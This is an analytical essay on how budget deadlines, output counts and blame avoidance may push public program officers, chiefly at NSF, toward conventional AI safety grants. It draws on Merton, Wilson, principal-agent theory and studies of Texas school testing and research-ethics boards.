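# Program officer incentives and goal displacement in public AI safety research funding

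## How public research programs choose what to fund

Program officers are the government employees who run research funding programs. They write the calls for proposals, choose the experts who review them, recommend which projects get money and oversee the grants. Some agencies call them program directors or program managers. They rarely make the final decision on an award, but agencies make few awards without their recommendation.

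A small number of these officers fund AI safety research, which aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Such harm could come from a robot that misreads its surroundings, or from people losing control of AI systems far more capable than themselves. One worry about these programs is goal displacement, in which the procedures, outputs or interests that should serve an organization's stated goal replace it. For example, an agency may set out to make AI safer, but its staff spend their days on budgets, deadlines and publication counts, and eventually a program that does well on those measures counts as a success whether or not anything became safer. How plausible this is depends on what officers get to decide.

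### From appropriation to award

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main American funder of basic research across the sciences, and it has run a dedicated AI safety program called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. *New Science's Report on the NSF* (Faherty, 2026) puts NSF's yearly budget at about $8.75 billion. Congress appropriates that money, and NSF then has to obligate it, or legally commit it to particular awards, before the funds expire. In a staff memorandum of December 1, NSF (2025) told its officers that the agency had to obligate as much of its 2026 money as possible by September 30, 2026, even though it had just lost 43 days to a government shutdown and had fewer staff.

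The officer's influence begins with the solicitation, the published call that states what a program will fund, who may apply and how reviewers will judge the proposals. A call for "provable guarantees for learned controllers" will attract control theorists, while a call for "ways in which advanced AI might deceive its operators" will attract a different and much smaller group. The effect of the wording is hard to study, because people who never applied leave no rejected proposals. NSF's biology directorate now plans fewer and broader solicitations, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biology societies. Broader calls shift more of the officer's choice to the selection stage.

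Once proposals arrive, the officer checks that each one is complete and fits the call, and can return it without review if it doesn't. NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) added another ground for return, which is having too little content for reviewers to assess. The officer usually decides how little is too little.

The next step is peer review, which NSF calls merit review, in which outside experts judge proposals. According to *Chapter III* of an earlier edition of NSF's grant manual, three to ten outside experts usually read a proposal alongside the program officer. Applicants may suggest reviewers or ask the agency to avoid certain people, but the officer chooses. In a young and disputed field, this choice may be the most consequential decision in the funding cycle. A panel of software verification experts would probably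 rank the same twenty proposals quite differently from a panel of researchers who worry about loss of control, even though both panels would be qualified.

NSF reviewers judge proposals on Intellectual Merit, the potential to advance knowledge, and Broader Impacts, the potential to benefit society. The National Science Board (2025), which sets NSF's policies, surveyed the agency's staff about these criteria. Of those who responded, 61% said they put more weight on Intellectual Merit, 34% weighed the two equally and 5% leaned toward Broader Impacts. Nearly all (96%) found it clear how to assess Intellectual Merit, against 53% for Broader Impacts. The survey didn't single out AI safety. Still, the main reason to fund safety research is its benefit to society, so a safety proposal's strongest point falls under the criterion that staff tend to weigh less and find less clear.

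The officer also controls how much discussion a proposal gets. In December 2025, NSF lowered the minimum number of reviews from three to two. When outside reviewers can't be found, an NSF employee can now write one of the two, and that employee can be the officer in charge of the proposal. Officers can decline low-scoring proposals without a panel discussion, and they can now recommend high-scoring ones without one too. Panelists can no longer ask to discuss a proposal that an officer has set aside. NSF presented these changes as relief for an overworked staff, which they surely are, but they also mean that fewer people can check an officer's opinion before it becomes a recommendation.

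The officer then writes the recommendation, and has discretion to recommend awards that do not follow the reviewers' ranking. NSF's *Phase II*, a 2009 description of the process, lists reasons for looking beyond the reviews, including a risky project's potential to transform a field and the need to build capacity in a new area. Officers also considered the projects already in the program's portfolio, which is the full set of projects it funds. If a panel's six favorite proposals all test image classifiers against the same kind of attack, an officer could recommend four of them and the ninth-ranked proposal, on a problem nobody else is studying. A cautious officer could also use this discretion to skip a strange proposal ranked second. The National Science Board wants officers to have as much discretion as possible over both decisions and portfolios.

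The officer can then negotiate the budget down, and NSF asks for a matching reduction in the project's scope if the cut reaches 10%. The officer can also help write the public abstract, in which NSF has to explain how the project serves the national interest. The officer's role in the abstract is the first explanation to check when a grant's public description sounds blander than the researcher's own papers, though researchers have their own reasons to write blandly.

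The division director, who is the program officer's superior, normally gives the final scientific approval. A grants officer then checks the finances and obligates the funds, generally within 30 days. NSF warns applicants that only a grants officer can commit its money, whatever a program officer may have told them. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) describes a July draft of the grant manual that would have sent funding recommendations through a review by senior leadership. *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026) reports that in November 2026 NSF backed away from its plan to follow the wider White House proposal to which that draft was partly tied.

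Grantees report on their projects after receiving an award. Outputs are things an agency can count, such as papers, trained students or workshops, while outcomes are the changes the agency exists to bring about. NSF expects each project to document its outputs, and it concedes that judging the effects of a small project in isolation is unlikely to mean much. That seems right, but it also means that the program officer's files mostly record outputs, while others are responsible for assessing outcomes across larger groups of projects.

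Other agencies divide funding decisions differently. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, outside panels score the applications, an advisory council reviews them again and institute directors decide, so program officers influence funding mainly through how they design the call for proposals. At the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and agencies modeled on it, a manager on a fixed term designs a program, picks the teams and can drop them midway. ARPA-E, the Energy Department's version, lets its program directors depart from the reviewers' ranking.

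### One officer's account of the job

Procedure manuals give a poor sense of program officers' daily work. In *The Quiet Power of Program Officers*, Ginexi, who draws on more than two decades at NIH, describes officers as translating broad priorities from Congress or the administration into feasible research. This involves deciding which questions are mature enough to support and which kinds of risk are acceptable, sometimes for a portfolio of $40–50 million spread over dozens of institutions. She says "not yet" was a far more common answer than "yes," and she rejects the idea that officers secretly pick winners or override peer review.

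Ginexi observes that a research design becomes a norm when a program rewards it, because applicants propose it, students learn it, and reviewers come to expect it. An officer can use this to widen the range of methods a field accepts. She recalls that at the National Institute on Drug Abuse, she and her colleagues brought statisticians and engineers into addiction research and backed methods that the field had not yet accepted. Acceptance took a long time, but she thinks the field benefited.

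This is one person's account, from a medical agency, and she wrote it partly to defend a job she believes is under attack. Officers who spent twenty years avoiding risk are unlikely to publish similar accounts. Still, her story is evidence against the idea that officers always drift toward convention. She also writes that when institutions stop supporting their program staff, risk aversion grows gradually and is easy to miss at first.

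### What goal displacement is, and what it isn't

A small lending library exists so that people can read, and it has rules about fines, damage and overdue loans to keep the books in circulation. After some years, the librarian might be proudest of the complete shelves and steer children away from the fragile volumes. Fewer people would then read, even though the librarian works hard, follows every rule, and never decided that the library's purpose was to own undamaged books. In 1940, the sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of how this process, called goal displacement, happens.

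Capture is a different problem from goal displacement. An agency is captured when an outside interest gets it to serve that interest, as would happen if a large AI company got a public program to pay for research the company wanted done anyway. Conflict-of-interest rules may help against capture, but they would do nothing in the library example, where nobody outside gains anything.

Elected officials are also entitled to change an agency's goal openly. In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed giving political appointees the power to approve grants. Many experts had objected to the idea because appointees may not be able to judge scientific merit, according to Scientific American's *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final approval*. They may well be right, but the proposal is not goal displacement in the sense used here, because the administration published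 the rule and invited comments on its attempt to change who decides, and voters can hold it responsible.

According to FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations*, a member of the administration's cost-cutting team at NSF wrote in May 2025 that the White House had just sent him a list of "misinformation related grants" to end. That was a political instruction, though not a public one. If NSF officers later avoided the subject without being told to, because they had seen what happened to those grants, that would be goal displacement. Distinguishing the two requires evidence of what officers did when they still had a choice, which a list of canceled grants doesn't provide.

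### The four pressures and the claim

The suspicion about AI safety funding rests on four pressures on program officers. They must spend the budget before it expires, which favors proposals that will pass review and sign-off without trouble. They have reason to spread awards widely, since more grants mean more satisfied applicants and a higher success rate to report. They must show countable outputs, which favors projects that will reliably produce papers. They also have reason to avoid describing the research as a way to prevent human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI, because such talk of existential risk is politically awkward.

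Direct evidence shows that at least the first two pressures exist. The 2025 memorandum states the spending deadline explicitly. It also orders NSF units to end any local practice of cutting every project's budget across the board to raise the funding rate, which suggests that at least one unit had been doing so. Neither fact shows that the pressure changed which projects won.

The claim under test is that these pressures together tilt AI safety portfolios toward conventional projects, meaning those with established methods, a probable publishable result and a topic that needs no defense before reviewers or politicians. The pressures would do this by encouraging blame avoidance, which means choosing the action least likely to bring criticism even when another would serve the goal better. For example, an officer might have to explain to a congressional committee why they funded a failed attempt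 to detect deception in future AI systems, but would never have to explain funding forty sound papers on classifier robustness.

A conventional portfolio would not prove that pressures on program officers had shaped it. Reviewers may be more cautious than officers. Researchers may propose conventional projects because they expect those to win, or because they believe in them. Conventional work may simply be better. Faherty also accuses NSF of favoring overly conservative research in general, so a conventional AI safety program might only reflect how the agency funds other fields. Supporting the claim would require evidence that officers could have chosen otherwise and that the pressures explain why they didn't.

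### Why AI safety is a hard case

Most funders struggle to connect grants to results, but they can usually see results of some kind. Ginexi's *Who Decides What Science Gets Done?* cites a 56% decline in heart disease deaths between 1950 and 1996, though NIH can't prove how much of that decline came from its grants.

For the most serious AI risks, the desired outcome is that a disaster does not happen, and a program officer can learn little from that. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe over twenty years is 10% without a research program and 5% with an excellent one. Someone who starts out thinking the program is equally likely to be excellent or useless then sees twenty years pass without a catastrophe. That outcome was 95% likely if the program was excellent and 90% likely if it was useless, so the probability that it was excellent rises from 50% to 0.95/(0.95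 + 0.90), or about 51%. An officer could halve the risk of catastrophe and retire with almost no evidence of having done so. A catastrophe would be stronger evidence about the program, but it would come too late to be useful.

Engineers can measure smaller failures within a single grant, for example by counting how often a learned driving system leaves its lane before and after a fix. Preventing those failures is a real safety goal, and an officer who funds such work may be doing what the solicitation asked for. But even an officer who cares about outcomes and ignores paper counts has a reason to prefer research whose outcomes can be measured before the grant ends.

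## Why a funding agency's means can replace its goal

In his classic account of goal displacement in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, Merton (1957) points out that a large office must be predictable, so its staff must follow rules reliably. This discipline depends on staff feeling that following the rules is their duty. Merton thinks this feeling usually becomes stronger than the work requires, and he compares the excess to the extra strength an engineer builds into a bridge.

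Over time, officials become loyal to the rule itself and lose sight of its purpose. This usually does no harm, because the rule fits most cases, but it causes trouble when a case arises that the rule's writers did not foresee. In Merton's example, the naturalization bureau reached an absurd result through defensible steps. Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole, declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen, and the law required five years of continuous residence. The bureau held that Byrd's expedition had taken him out of the country, although he had sailed under the American flag and lived at a base in a region the United States claimed. It said it could not treat the base as American soil without trespassing on international questions.

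Funding agencies require complete proposals, enough content for reviewers to assess, and a budget that matches the work, so that public money goes to sound research. The people who wrote these rules could easily have failed to foresee an unconventional AI safety proposal. For example, a researcher who wants to study how people could keep control of AI systems more capable than today's can't offer preliminary results from such a system. A program officer who returned the proposal for having too little content would be following the manual, even if the research was sound.

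Merton also borrows the economist Thorstein Veblen's idea of "trained incapacity", in which skills that worked under old conditions become blind spots under new ones. An officer who spent ten years picking out strong computer vision proposals has learned to look for good datasets and clear baselines. Those are excellent criteria in computer vision, but the officer can infer much less from their absence in a field where researchers still disagree about what the problem is.

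Merton argues that officials' careers reinforce the habit of treating means as goals, because lifelong employment, promotion by seniority and a pension produce "timidity, conservatism, and technicism." He doesn't think self-interest is the main cause, though, and says officials also take pride in their craft and resist changes that others impose on it. The encyclopedia entry *goals-displacement*, which credits Robert Michels's study of the German Social Democratic Party with first noting the process, says the new goals often serve employees' interests. On Merton's account, a conscientious program officer is as prone to goal displacement as a selfish one, and possibly more so.

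Merton's evidence consists of illustrations. The Balchen story, which came from a newspaper, is memorable because it is extreme. It shows that displacement can happen but not how often, and Merton ended by calling for empirical studies of how bureaucracies shape the people in them.

### Goals that nobody can observe

Merton's argument applies to any office with rules, including offices whose success is easy to see. *Goal displacement and the intangibility of organizational goals* (Warner and Havens, 1968) connects displacement to how intangible the goal is. If a road department becomes absorbed in its paperwork, drivers still hit potholes, and their complaints pull the staff back toward the roads. An agency whose goal is "trustworthy AI" has no such visible sign of failure. Its staff still have to decide what to do each week and report something at the end of the year, so they work toward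 whatever they can record, even if nobody decides to abandon the goal.

Some goals within a single program are also less tangible than others, since lane-keeping errors are far easier to count than narrow escapes from a loss of control. Goal displacement could therefore shift a program toward the part of safety that is easiest to measure, even if every grant still funded safety research.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson (1989) sorted agencies by whether managers can see what their employees do, which he called outputs, and what results from that work, which he called outcomes. Managers can see both in a production organization, only outputs in a procedural organization, only outcomes in a craft organization, and neither in a coping organization.

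A research funder looks mostly procedural, in that a division director can see every award, review and deadline but not whether the awards made AI safer. The director can therefore only check how a program officer works. An officer who used the required number of reviewers and documented the decision did well, as far as anyone can tell. Merton also concluded that procedure can replace the goal, but he attributed this to officials' loyalty to procedure. The director would rely on procedure even if no one in the agency felt that loyalty.

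A program officer's job doesn't fit neatly into one of Wilson's categories. Some of an officer's most important work, such as deciding whom to ask for a review, is hard for a superior to judge, which makes that part of the job more like what Wilson calls coping. In *On Categories and the Countability of Things Bureaucratic*, Carpenter (2020) urges scholars to turn from categories like Wilson's back toward interpretation, and a job that fits two categories at once is a fair reason to do so.

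Researchers can at least measure observability. Resh and Cho (2019), in *Revisiting James Q. Wilson's Bureaucracy*, coded more than 20,000 objectives that American federal agencies stated between 2000 and 2012 by whether an agency's own work could account for meeting them. They found that politicization lowered performance in craft and production agencies, as Wilson would have expected. This result concerns who should lead an agency and doesn't show that agencies with hidden outcomes drift from their goals, but it suggests that whether outcomes are visible affects how agencies perform.

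Wilson also thought, in *What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It*, that government managers attend to constraints more than to tasks. An agency can't keep its surplus, can't hire and spend as it sees fit, and must serve goals that outsiders choose. If it has to return unspent money on September 30, it has no financial reason to save any. Wilson adds that a legislature has little interest in making one motor vehicle office much better than the rest, and would rather have people equally dissatisfied everywhere. Legislators may feel the same way about grants, and so may dislike it when a program officer puts most of a budget into two extraordinary teams and leaves other applicants dissatisfied.

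Vague goals often start with politics. Pandey and Wright, in *Connecting the Dots in Public Management*, surveyed managers in state human service agencies and found that certain kinds of political influence made an agency's goals more ambiguous. This left managers less sure of their own roles, partly because ambiguity brought more bureaucracy. They also suggest that some of what economists call shirking may be confusion among managers who answer to several political overseers. A program officer who picks low-risk projects may therefore be responding to conflicting demands rather than being timid or lazy. For example, one committee may want American leadership in AI while another wants safeguards, and funding a sound paper on robustness would offend neither.

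### When only one task counts

Economists reached a similar conclusion by studying pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) models an employer and a worker whose job has several parts. In one example, a teacher can teach basic skills, which a standardized test measures, or encourage creative thinking, which the test does not measure.

Let t₁ be the worker's effort on the measured task and t₂ the effort on the unmeasured one. Together they cost the worker C(t₁, t₂) in time and trouble. The employer observes only

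x = t₁ + ε

where ε is random error. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a₁ for each unit of x. The worker increases each kind of effort until a little more would cost as much as it earns. Extra t₂ earns nothing, so the worker settles where

C₁ = a₁ and C₂ = 0

with C₁ and C₂ standing for the cost of slightly more effort on each task. If the employer now raises a₁ a little, t₁ goes up, and t₂ changes at the rate

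dt₂/da₁ = −C₁₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²)

C₁₂ measures how much harder effort on one task becomes when effort on the other increases. It is positive when the tasks compete for the same hours. The denominator is also positive, because the model assumes that effort gets steadily harder. The expression is therefore negative, which means that rewarding the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. If the tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the reward increases effort on both.

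The employer's best reward takes this loss into account:

a₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the employer of slightly more effort on each task, r is the worker's aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of the error. The term subtracted in the numerator, B₂C₁₂/C₂₂, is the damage to the unmeasured task. If it is large enough, the employer should pay nothing for measured performance, even when the measurement is perfect. In the extreme case where the worker doesn't mind which task an hour goes to, any positive reward for t₁ drives t₂ to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a home renovation in which careful work is essential but can't be measured, while finishing on time can. They prove that the homeowner should pay a fixed price with no bonus for speed, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

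For a program officer, t₁ might be the work of running a portfolio that reliably produces papers, and t₂ the work of finding out whether a strange proposal matters, which could mean calling researchers, reading outside one's own field and arguing with a division director. Both tasks compete for the officer's time.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model is hard to apply to program officers because they earn salaries, and nobody at NSF gets a bonus for each paper. In the model, a worker on a fixed wage still does a reasonable amount of work, because some work is pleasant, and is willing to divide it however the employer asks. Read literally, the model predicts that a salaried officer told to look for important AI safety research will look for it. Displacement needs some other reward for the count, such as promotion, praise or a bigger budget next year. Wilson observed that nonfinancial incentives matter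 relatively more when the law mutes financial ones, so such rewards could be strong. Whether they are strong at a particular agency is an empirical question. Bohte and Meier later looked for displacement in schools, with test scores as x.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also explain why employers impose more rules when they can't measure good work. An employer who can't reward such work can still forbid distractions from it. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A funder that followed this advice would put unconventional research in a separate program, whose officer wouldn't have to report paper counts or weigh unconventional proposals against safer ones.

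### Credit and blame

The theory so far does not explain why failure would be worse than the absence of success. Weaver gave a reason in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986). He argued that politicians try harder to avoid blame for unpopular actions than to claim credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. He listed their favorite strategies, including keeping a subject off the agenda, finding a scapegoat, passing the buck and jumping on the bandwagon. In *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (2013), he argued that this kind of politics tends to end in stalemate.

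Program officers aren't politicians, and most are unknown to voters, but the argument still applies to them if the politicians above them pass down the asymmetry between blame and credit. Christopher Hood described blame games as contests between blame makers and blame takers, and Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) apply the distinction to officeholders generally, who avoid blame to protect the goals they pursue in a public career. There is some evidence that officials do end up as blame takers. According to The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants — but not so keen on praise*, Moynihan and Nielsen found that performance data made elected officials more willing to hold bureaucrats responsible when it showed poor performance, but not when it showed good performance.

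An officer could easily use Weaver's strategies for avoiding blame. Leaving loss of control out of a solicitation keeps it off the agenda. Following the panel's ranking passes the buck, since an officer who agrees with the experts is hard to blame. An officer may also avoid blame for the sake of the mission. If one ridiculous-sounding grant title could cost a small AI safety program its whole budget, declining that grant protects all the others. Outsiders could not tell this officer from one who only wanted to avoid trouble.

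### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a program officer can fund one of two AI safety projects. The conventional project will probably work. The unconventional one probably won't, but would be worth ten times as much if it did. The officer gains 1 point for any success and loses 2 for any visible failure, whatever the project was worth.

| | Conventional | Unconventional |
|---|---|---|
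| Chance of success | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| Value to the mission if it succeeds | 1 | 10 |
| Expected value to the mission | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Officer's expected payoff | 0.7 | −1.55 |

The officer's payoff is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 from the conventional project and 0.15 × 1 − 0.85 × 2 = −1.55 from the unconventional one. The officer therefore does better by funding the conventional project, even though the unconventional one would do more for the mission.

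Real officers presumably also care about the mission. Suppose that, on top of the career payoff, the officer receives s times the mission value of whatever they fund. The conventional project is then worth 0.7 + 0.9s to them and the unconventional one −1.55 + 1.5s, so they prefer the unconventional project only if s exceeds 3.75. An officer who valued a unit of progress on AI safety as much as the credit for a successful grant would have s = 1. They would still choose the conventional project, which would be worth 1.6 to them, compared with −0.05 for the unconventional one.

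An agency that told its officers not to fear failure but kept counting successes would fix only part of the problem. Even with no penalty for failure, the officer would expect a credit of 0.9 from the conventional project and 0.15 from the unconventional one, and s would still have to exceed 1.25 for the officer to choose the unconventional project. The penalty triples this threshold, but the threshold would exist without it because the officer gets the same credit for a success worth 1 as for a success worth 10.

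Judging projects as a group considerably weakens the incentive to avoid unconventional work. If an officer funds ten unconventional projects whose chances are independent, the probability that all ten fail is 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.20, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about 0.80. Their expected value to the mission is 15, against 9 for ten conventional projects. Suppose the officer's superiors judge the ten as a group, giving a credit of 10 if any project succeeds and a penalty of 20 if none does. The officer then expects about 4 from the unconventional portfolio and about 10 from the conventional one. An officer who cares only about career would still choose the conventional projects, but the weight s that an officer must place on the mission to choose the unconventional ones falls from 3.75 to about 1.

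This depends on the projects being independent. If all ten rely on researchers being able to read an AI system's intentions from its internal workings, and researchers can't, all ten will fail. It also depends on who is judging. NSF sees little point in judging small projects one at a time, but a politician who wants to embarrass the agency can do so with a single grant.

### What each pressure should leave behind

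If the need to spend the budget before it expires affects what officers choose, the awards they recommend in the last weeks of the fiscal year should be more conventional than those the same program makes earlier. An unusual project raises questions from the division director and the grants officer, and late in the year the officer doesn't have time to answer them. The difference should be smaller where an agency can carry money into the next year. This comparison only works for programs that make awards throughout the year.

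Program officers who want to spread money across many awards should favor smaller ones. Among proposals with similar reviews, they should reject expensive ones more often, especially when applications rise and the budget doesn't. This would affect the kind of research an agency funds, because a small grant can extend an existing method but usually can't pay for building a new one. At NSF, officers trying to stretch their money may also make unusually many budget cuts just below the 10% that triggers a reduction in scope.

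If reporting a number, such as papers per grant, changes what an agency funds, then after the reporting begins its portfolio should shift toward projects likely to raise that number. A shift that began earlier probably has another cause.

If program officers avoid politically awkward subjects, the same project should do better under some descriptions than others. An applicant who proposes to test whether AI systems behave differently when nobody is watching could present the work as reliability engineering or as a precaution against human extinction. The extinction framing should lower the chance of an award, particularly after politicians have attacked the subject. Researchers could also compare applicants' original summaries with the public abstracts that officers help to write. If only the abstracts changed, the agency still funded the same research, and its goal was not displaced in the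 choice of projects. If politicians began demanding work on loss of control, officers who had avoided the phrase would have a strong reason to start using it.

### Objections

Many program officers are scientists who took the job because they care about the field, and Ginexi's account of backing unfamiliar methods at NIH describes one. Wilson describes at length what discourages public managers, then says that many of them try hard anyway. In the worked example, such people have a high s, and they choose the unconventional project if s is high enough. This objection seriously weakens the versions of the theory that rest on career incentives. It weakens Merton's version less, because his rule-bound officials are devoted to their work. A scientist can also be devoted to the standards of a discipline, and those standards may be what makes an unconventional proposal look weak.

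Short terms should also change the incentives. Merton's official has a pension and decades of seniority to protect, whereas a DARPA manager leaves after a few years. If failures become visible only after the manager leaves, the penalty in the worked example disappears and the threshold for s falls to 1.25. But successes may also arrive too late, which gives managers who want something to show before leaving a reason to prefer quick results. Some managers will later work among the researchers they funded, which gives them a reason to please those researchers. Short terms clearly remove some pressures, but whether they favor unconventional research overall is hard to settle by argument.

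The most serious objection is that the theory can explain almost anything after the fact. If the portfolio is cautious, officers were avoiding blame. If it is bold, they were mission-driven or jumping on a bandwagon, which Weaver also lists as a way to avoid blame. Pandey and Wright mention surveys in which public managers reported no more ambiguity about their goals than private managers did, which seems to count against a theory that depends on public goals being vague. A defender could reply that the managers see no ambiguity because they have already replaced the vague goal with a clear one. That may be true, but if low reported ambiguity also counts as support for the theory, these surveys can't test it.

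Anyone who argues that these four pressures lead program officers to favor conventional proposals needs to say in advance what evidence would count against the theory. One test would use a program whose officers face all four pressures and can depart from the reviewers' ranking. Outside experts would rate how conventional every proposal was, funded or declined, without knowing which ones won. If the officers' departures from the ranking usually favored less conventional proposals, the theory would be wrong about those officers. Even if the final portfolio looked conventional, the cause would have to be the reviewers or the applicants. ARPA-E offers something close to this test because its program directors do depart from the ranking. The test is harder to run elsewhere because funders rarely release the proposals they decline.

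## Agencies judged by countable outputs

In the 1990s, Texas rated its public schools by how many of their students passed a state test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills. Bohte and Meier (2000), in *Goal Displacement*, used those schools to test the idea of goal displacement, which Merton had supported with anecdotes. Much like Wilson, they start from the premise that overseers count an agency's outputs because its outcomes are hard to judge, which gives staff a reason to raise the count even when that doesn't serve the goal. They call it "organizational cheating" when an agency deliberately manipulates the count to make its work look as good as possible.

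Texas schools had strong reasons to care about their pass rates. According to the school policy magazine Education Next (2022), the state calculated separate rates for white, African American, Hispanic and economically disadvantaged students if the group made up at least 10% of the school. The lowest pass rate of any group on any test determined the whole school's rating. Local newspapers often printed the ratings across a full page. A Low-Performing rating triggered an evaluation that could end in layoffs or closure, while a high rating could bring the school money.

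A school could raise its pass rate by teaching more students to pass, or by testing fewer of those who would fail. Suppose its rating depends on a group of 40 students, 24 of whom (60%) would pass. If the school exempts eight of the other 16 from the test, the pass rate rises to 24 out of 32, or 75%, without any student learning more math.

Bohte and Meier counted it as cheating when a district liberally exempted certain students from the test in the hope of raising its overall pass rate. They found that cheating was associated with scarce resources and extreme task demands. This suggests that staff manipulate a number when they can't reach it by doing the work, not necessarily because they are dishonest. But a district with many struggling students may also have more students who really need an exemption. A spokeswoman for the state education agency told Education Week (2000) that schools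 used discretion to decide whether individual special education students could take the test. An analysis for an Austin newspaper concluded that nobody yet knew whether the exemptions had caused ratings to rise.

Better evidence comes from comparing the state test with one that carried no penalties. *Accountability Texas-style* (2012) describes a study of a large urban Texas district whose schools disproportionately kept low-achieving elementary students out of the state test, through special education exemptions, language exemptions and missing scores. The district's gains on the state test did not appear on the Stanford Achievement Test, which had no consequences for schools. The two tests may have covered somewhat different material, but if students had learned much more, both should have shown some of the gain. Yet the state's official numbers looked excellent, with the share of students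 passing every part of the test rising from 56% to 78% within a few years of 1994, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Texas Offers Hard Lessons on School Accountability*.

The cheating that Bohte and Meier describe is relevant to program officers because it consists of choices that schools had the authority to make. Outright fraud also happens, as when teachers and administrators in Atlanta altered test results. *The ethical implications of altering public sector accountability models* (2018) concludes that performance models damage employees' ethical behavior in vulnerable organizations. But a program officer who wanted better numbers could get them without fraud by choosing safer proposals, which is a normal part of the job.

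In a later study, *Not With A Bang, But A Whimper*, Meier and Bohte (2003) followed more than 1,000 Texas districts over four years to see when public organizations fail to produce the outputs their political overseers ask for. They found no relationship between failure and how much bureaucracy a district had, but failures were more common in districts with multiple goals and harder tasks. The study doesn't measure displacement directly, but it suggests that simplifying an agency's administration would not be enough. A program charged with both American leadership in AI and protection from AI has multiple goals and a hard task.

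### Inspectors and research-ethics boards

The results of regulatory inspection are harder to observe than those of schooling, because inspectors succeed when accidents and violations don't happen. AI safety funders resemble them in this respect. *Indications of Goal Displacement in Regulatory Enforcement Agencies* draws on the reports of enforcement professionals from several regulatory fields, who described three types of displacement as having the most impact: calamities narrowed their agencies' goals, while constant reorganization and strict output management diverted agencies from those goals. Under strict output management, for example, an inspector who must make 200 visits a year has a reason to visit small, tidy sites and leave the complicated chemical plant for later.

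These are the impressions of people inside the agencies, who may prefer to blame management for poor results. They also see things that outsiders cannot, such as which sites their colleagues avoid. *Indications of goal displacement induced by budget cuts and output management* (2023), a case study of one Dutch enforcement agency, found three types of displacement, each of which seemed to weaken the agency substantially in a different way. It links them to repeated budget cuts combined with a strong culture of output management. In Texas, too, scarce resources coincided with the manipulation of a counted output. NSF's program officers currently face scarce resources, but it is much less clear that anyone judges them by a count.

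AI safety funding could also narrow after a calamity. After a widely reported accident with a self-driving car, an agency might put most of its safety money into self-driving cars. That would be a sensible response to new evidence up to a point, but it would leave less money for preventing failures that haven't happened yet.

Huizinga and de Bree (2021), in *Exploring the Risk of Goal Displacement in Regulatory Enforcement Agencies*, argue that inspectors are vulnerable to goal displacement because their agencies can't easily tell whether they have achieved their goals. They conclude that displacement may be much more common than people assume where agencies have no tradition of evaluating their effects afterward. The argument is theoretical, and researchers would struggle to confirm displacement in an agency that never evaluates its effects because they would have little evidence to work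 with.

Institutional review boards, which review research on human subjects to protect the people who take part, have the same problem. *Goal Displacement and the Protection of Human Subjects* (Meier and Calderon, 2016) brought the concept of goal displacement to the debate about these boards. The suspicion is that boards have come to put paperwork ahead of protecting participants, because anyone can check whether a consent form is complete, but an injury prevented by a reviewer's good question can't be observed.

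Institutional review boards' paperwork and staff have grown. *Regulating Human Research* describes how professional administrators replaced the clerks who had worked under faculty chairs, and by 2007 more than half of the respondents to one survey had at least three full-time staff in their offices. Joan Sieber, who edited a journal on research ethics, said in *Combating 'mission creep' in IRB review* that the boards generate enormous amounts of paperwork but that nobody has a way to find out whether they protect human subjects.

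The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reached a similar conclusion. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) counts about 2,300 U.S. boards and notes that one of the agencies overseeing them aims for only three or four routine inspections a year. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *The Problem*, GAO found that the two federal offices responsible for the boards had not assessed whether they work, largely because the offices had not decided how to.

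None of this shows that boards protect people less well than they used to, since thick files may be the result of careful review. But displacement would be hardest to notice in organizations like these, whose outputs are visible but whose outcomes nobody measures. GAO's recommendation lists some ways to address this, including mock protocols, in which an overseer submits an invented study with a planted flaw to see whether the board catches it. A research funder could run a similar test by sending the same unconventional proposal to two differently composed panels.

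### What NSF reports under the performance law

The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993, which Congress updated in 2010, requires federal agencies to set goals and report their progress. NSF's early reports under the law mostly covered goals for its own procedures. In fiscal year 2001, NSF met its goals for average award size and for program officers' use of the two merit review criteria. It missed its goals for proposal decision time, award length and the share of awards going to new investigators. Outside accountants checked most of these figures, but they can't judge whether longer awards produce better science.

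The size and length goals oppose one of the four pressures on program officers, the pressure to spread money over many small awards. Doing so lowers the average award size, so a target for larger awards should discourage it.

NSF also had goals for scientific results. In fiscal 2002, it met 18 of its 23 goals, including all four outcome goals, and all five misses were in management. In 2003, it met 70% of its goals, again including all four outcome goals. The research may well have been good in both years. But if an agency meets its outcome goals every time and fails only on procedure, staff who want a better report next year will work on procedure.

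The time NSF takes to decide on a proposal is the longest-running of these measures. NSF reported that in each fiscal year from 2004 to 2008 it met a goal of telling 70% of applicants within six months whether it would fund them. Its *FY 2026 Annual Performance Plan* and *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan and FY 2025 Annual Performance Report* show that it has done worse in more recent years.

| Fiscal year | Target for decisions within 182 days | Result | Average months to a decision |
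|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 75% | 65% | 5.83 |
| 2022 | 75% | 66% | 5.80 |
| 2023 | 70% | 70% | 5.60 |
| 2024 | 70% | 66% | 5.87 |
| 2025 | none | 55% | 6.49 |

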